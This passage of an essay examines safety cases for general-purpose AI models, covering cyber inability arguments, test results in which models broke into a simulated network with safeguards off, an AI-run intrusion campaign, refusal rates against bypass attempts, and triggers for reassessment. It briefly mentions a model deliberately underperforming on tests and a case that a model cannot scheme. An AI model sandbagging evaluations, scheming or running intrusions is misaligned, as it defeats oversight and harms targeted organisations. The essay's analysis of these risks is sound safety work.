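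A more worrying objection is that staff could end up ticking the same boxes after every declaration without thinking. Safety cases have turned into paper exercises before. Requiring numbers would help, since it is harder to write "no change" beside 30 flags a shift when the assumed number is 15, though a tired manager could still copy yesterday's figures.

Organisations sometimes review their systems without a legal duty to do so, as Michigan's hospital did with its sepsis alarm. But Waymo's hotline failed dispatchers in June 2025 and again, much more seriously, that December. A legal duty to review it might have led to an earlier repair, though one case isn't enough evidence that it would have.

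On balance, a narrow duty looks worthwhile. Within 24 hours of a declaration, the operator would compare its listed assumptions with current figures, choose a mode of operation and send the regulator a short record of both. It would have to revise the safety case only if an assumption had failed and it wanted to keep using the system beyond a fixed period. This would add little work where nothing had changed and would close the gap in rules that require a review only after a new software version or an injury.

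Twenty-four hours is too long to wait in a blackout, so robotaxis would still depend on geofencing and the company's own alerts. The duty would be more useful in an epidemic or after an earthquake, when conditions can stay abnormal for weeks and staff may stop noticing.

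## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

A robotaxi company or a hospital can list the assumptions it would check after a declared emergency. Making such a list is harder for a company that runs a general-purpose AI model, because millions of people use the same model for whatever they like. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal to apply safety cases to the most capable models, describes widespread, open-ended use as normal for them.

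That proposal was one of several in 2024 that built on the usefulness of safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, made safety cases a research topic that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind mentioned them in their safety frameworks, which explain how a developer will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Engineers in other industries start the safety case during design and maintain it until the system is retired. In most AI safety cases, the only argument is that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no dangerous ability. Aircraft makers test their aircraft too, but their safety cases also cover design decisions. A case written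 mainly for release is also poorly suited to later changes.

### The argument that a model cannot help

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual argument in full for cyberattacks. This is an inability argument, which is an argument that the model could not give attackers dangerous help even without safeguards.

The template divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer picks the easiest routes to serious harm, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Each route has an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert" wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that even with the model's help, this person would perform worse than a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level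 up.

Nobody can test this on a real power grid, so the developer uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The developer decides which score counts as apprentice level by running experiments with people of known skill or asking experts, and then tests the model. The developer also has to argue that the testers brought out the model's full ability, for example by giving it tools and extra training, and that the model didn't deliberately do badly.

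The developer can't test for novel attacks in this way because nobody knows what they will look like. Instead, it promises to monitor for them, revise the safety case if they appear, and take the model offline quickly in an emergency.

| Premise | About the model or the world? | What could suddenly make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen attackers, methods and targets cover the easiest routes to serious harm | World | A different kind of attacker starts using models |
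| The exercises resemble attacks on real systems | World | A new type of flaw becomes common |
| The score thresholds match what each kind of attacker can do | World | A free tool makes novices more capable |
| The model scored below the threshold | Model | The developer updates the model |
| The testers got the best out of the model | Both | Someone publishes a better way to run it |
| The developer will notice novel attacks and respond in time | World | An attack spreads within hours |

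The template includes no separate claim about how fast defenders repair flaws, although the harm depends on it. A novice who finds a flaw that the electricity company has already fixed can do little damage with it. Repair speed is therefore an unstated deployment assumption, like the mobile network in the hospital example.

The weakest part of the template is probably its claim about novel attacks, which a shock would test most. Feakins and colleagues object that this claim rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Goemans and colleagues list two doubts of their own about it: harm may come faster than anyone can respond, and developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

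### Attackers and their other tools

The template's example concerns a beginner who becomes more skilled, but a skilled group can also benefit by having a model do much of the work. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* discusses a campaign against roughly 30 organisations that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A model ran most of the intrusion. Testing whether novices reach apprentice level would provide little evidence about that danger. Goemans and colleagues had already listed larger and more frequent attacks as a subject for further work.

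The premise about other tools goes out of date even if the attackers stay the same. Suppose novices score 20 points on the exercises with only an internet search and 35 with the developer's model, while apprentices score 50. The claim holds until someone releases a free model that raises novices' scores to 45 by itself and to 55 with both models. The claim is then false, although the developer's model hasn't changed. If novices scored only 46 with both models, the claim would still be true and the developer's model would seem to add almost nothing, but novices would be far more dangerous than before. The comparison with human drivers in 2020 had the same weakness.

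The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models, which people can reach only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. In 2026, the best open-weight models it tested performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The institute treats the longer end of the 2026 range as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulated networks.

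A developer could build in a safety margin, but it is hard to know how long it will last. The institute measures ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 that it doubled every 4.7 months. Newer models then beat that projection too. A threefold margin would last nearly 13 months at the first rate but only seven and a half at the second, in which case a yearly review would come too late.

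### The end of inability for the strongest models

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The network had stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

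The network had taken five months to build and secure. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both Astra models tried out ideas and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues could still call novel attacks by AI speculative.

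Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several reasons why this result doesn't prove that the models could do the same to a real company: no security team was watching, the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute still regards the result as a minimum, because a different setup might bring out more ability. It also says that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed, might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. That possibility is a problem for inability arguments, which depend on failed attempts as evidence.

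The result concerns a new OpenAI product that needs its own safety case anyway, but for the maker of a weaker model it is a change in the outside world, because attackers may soon have something better. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on, so attackers don't have that capability straight away. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, though, something similar could be freely available by the summer of 2027. The institute warns that the gap so far does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability.

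Once a developer can no longer argue that its model is unable to cause serious harm, it has to argue that its safeguards will prevent that harm. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounts that seem risky face stricter limits and closer monitoring. The improvement is large, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, one answer is not a whole attack, and monitoring might stop the account after the third attempt. The safety case therefore depends heavily on monitoring, and if people have to review the accounts it flags, a sudden wave of attacks could overload them as the blackout overloaded Waymo's assistants.

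### Many more flaws, somewhat more attacks

The assumption about defenders became harder to justify in 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published software flaws by 13 November, while a different count gave 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people searching for flaws with AI.

VulnCheck found that the share of flaws attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%, compared with 2.7% in late 2023 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). Flaws found with AI were no more likely to be exploited than others, with 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, used in attacks.

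If the total number of flaws grows and the share exploited holds steady, more flaws are exploited. Three organisations have measured the increase, each using its own list and period. Garrity, Hinton (2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*) and Greig (2026, *Google*) give their figures.

| Who counted | Comparison | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
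| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 with the half-year before | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Cisco Talos | Autumn 2026 with a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google | January to August 2026 with 2025, for exploited flaws | Doubled between January and August | 141, up from 127 in all of 2025 |

Google's figures work out to about 18 exploited flaws a month, up two-thirds from 11. All three counts show more attacks, but none shows attacks growing as fast as the list of flaws.

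The total number of flaws also matters to the people who repair them. Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month before June 2026 and 1,415 in October. When the October flaws were published, attackers were known to have exploited one of them. A company that can test and install 200 fixes a month would have ended October about 1,200 behind, but it might have been reasonably safe if it had installed the fix for the exploited flaw first. A safety case that assumes defenders repair every flaw within 30 days would therefore have failed in 2026, but it may have held if it assumed only that they repair exploited flaws quickly.

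Even the second version has limits. In the first half of 2026, 23% of exploited flaws were already under attack on or before the day of publication, so even immediate repair after publication would have been too late to prevent those attacks. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Garrity also warns that attackers often take months or years to use a flaw, so the 1.4% may rise as the 2026 flaws get older, and a low value is weak evidence about next year.

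Defenders use AI too. The UK government has run weekly sessions in which staff used the newest models to search public government code for flaws before attackers could exploit them. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. If that's right, the bad period is when people find flaws faster than they can fix them, and a developer writing a safety case now needs to explain how it would get through that period.

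### Crisis use and events after training

An inability argument covers a few catastrophic dangers, but not the advice a chatbot gives during a blackout. In a crisis, the questions people ask can change within an hour.

Suppose a chatbot answers 50 million questions a day, and one in 10,000 is about an emergency at home, such as how to run a generator or store insulin without a fridge. If 1% of those 5,000 answers are dangerous, the chatbot gives 50 dangerous answers a day. If a large blackout raises the share of emergency questions to one in 50, the same model gets a million of them a day and gives 10,000 dangerous answers. This is the same operating-profile formula as before, but while a robotaxi company knows that dark junctions exist and can count them, a chatbot's developer may never have made a category for questions about insulin.

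10,000 dangerous answers would not necessarily cause 10,000 extra injuries, because some people might have had no better advice that day. A developer could prepare by writing a few hundred test questions for each common disaster and asking doctors and fire officers to check the answers.

The second route is a form of concept shift that arises because a model's training data end on a certain date. A model that answers from training alone has no record of an earthquake that happened this morning. Its output may state that it lacks this information, but it may also state that no earthquake happened or describe an older one.

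Web search helps, provided the software runs a search and the model relies on the results over its training data. But the answers then depend on early reports, which are often wrong. On the day of the San Francisco blackout, a chatbot that accurately quoted the power company's repair estimates would have misled people. A high score on questions about settled events is therefore poor evidence of how well a model will answer in the first hours of a new one. A better test would consist of daily questions about the previous day's news, with search switched on and a person checking a sample of the answers.

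Search weakens the cyber argument because it lets a model read about security flaws published after its training data was collected. The Zero Energy runs had no internet access, so they did not measure what the models could do with such information.

### When a developer has to assess again

Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI in 2024, using the cyber template as their example and borrowing safety performance indicators from UL 4600. To monitor the template's premises about the outside world, a developer could track the best open-weight model's score on the same exercises, or the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack. The score could trigger a new assessment when any open-weight model reaches apprentice level. Both figures already exist in some form, but other organisations produce them and could stop.

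Developers' own frameworks mostly use other triggers for reassessment. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of these frameworks. Anthropic's once required a new assessment when the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold, but a later version replaced this with risk reports every three to six months. A fixed schedule is better for catching outside changes than a trigger tied to the model, because someone will at least look, but a shock in the first week after a report could go unassessed for months.

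Other triggers are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises to repeat its risk assessments if certain thresholds are met, and whose example, "technology matures", can't be tied to a particular day. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that a Google DeepMind model is unable to scheme, meaning to secretly pursue its own goals. It recommends that such a case specify the conditions under which it stops being valid, and that new threat intelligence or a change in the scope of deployment should start a reassessment. Of the documents here, it has the clearest trigger based on the outside world.

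Triggers can also disappear between versions of a framework. Zhu found that 75% of the changes to commitments weakened or removed them, and that developers' own accounts failed to clearly identify 64% of material changes, or 30% on a more lenient reading. An AI model did the first round of coding and only Zhu checked it, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. California requires large developers to publish a changed framework within 30 days and justify the change, but it doesn't require them to list every commitment that changed.

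### Where vehicles and hospitals are a poor guide

Much of the comparison with robotaxis holds. The inability template has the same kinds of hidden assumptions as a robotaxi's safety case, and a developer can monitor many of them and prepare restricted modes. OpenAI already has something like a restricted mode, since it offers the version of GPT-6.2 with fewer cyber refusals only to approved security users.

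The lack of a bounded domain is a serious difference because it leaves a general-purpose model with no obvious moment at which to stop, whereas a robotaxi can stop at the edge of its operational design domain (ODD). The model also keeps changing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that aircraft software stays fixed after certification, while developers keep retraining AI models and connecting them to new tools, and people discover some abilities only after release.

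There are also few failure rates to put into a formula. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative limit on risk because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. Zero Energy does give a rough success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on that network is probably above 78%. But no one can convert that into a number of successful attacks a year on real companies, because those companies have defenders and attackers would first have to get past OpenAI's safeguards.

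The sharpest difference is that an open-weight model cannot be withdrawn. A hospital can go back to paper charts, and a developer can switch off a closed model. Once weights are open, copies are on other people's computers, and the developer cannot recall them or restore safeguards that users have removed, so the template's emergency procedure would have no effect. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a safety case for an open model needs more foresight. Its developer would have to argue before release that the model will remain acceptably safe with whatever tools attackers have two or three years later. At the rates of progress measured in 2026, it is hard to see what evidence could support that.
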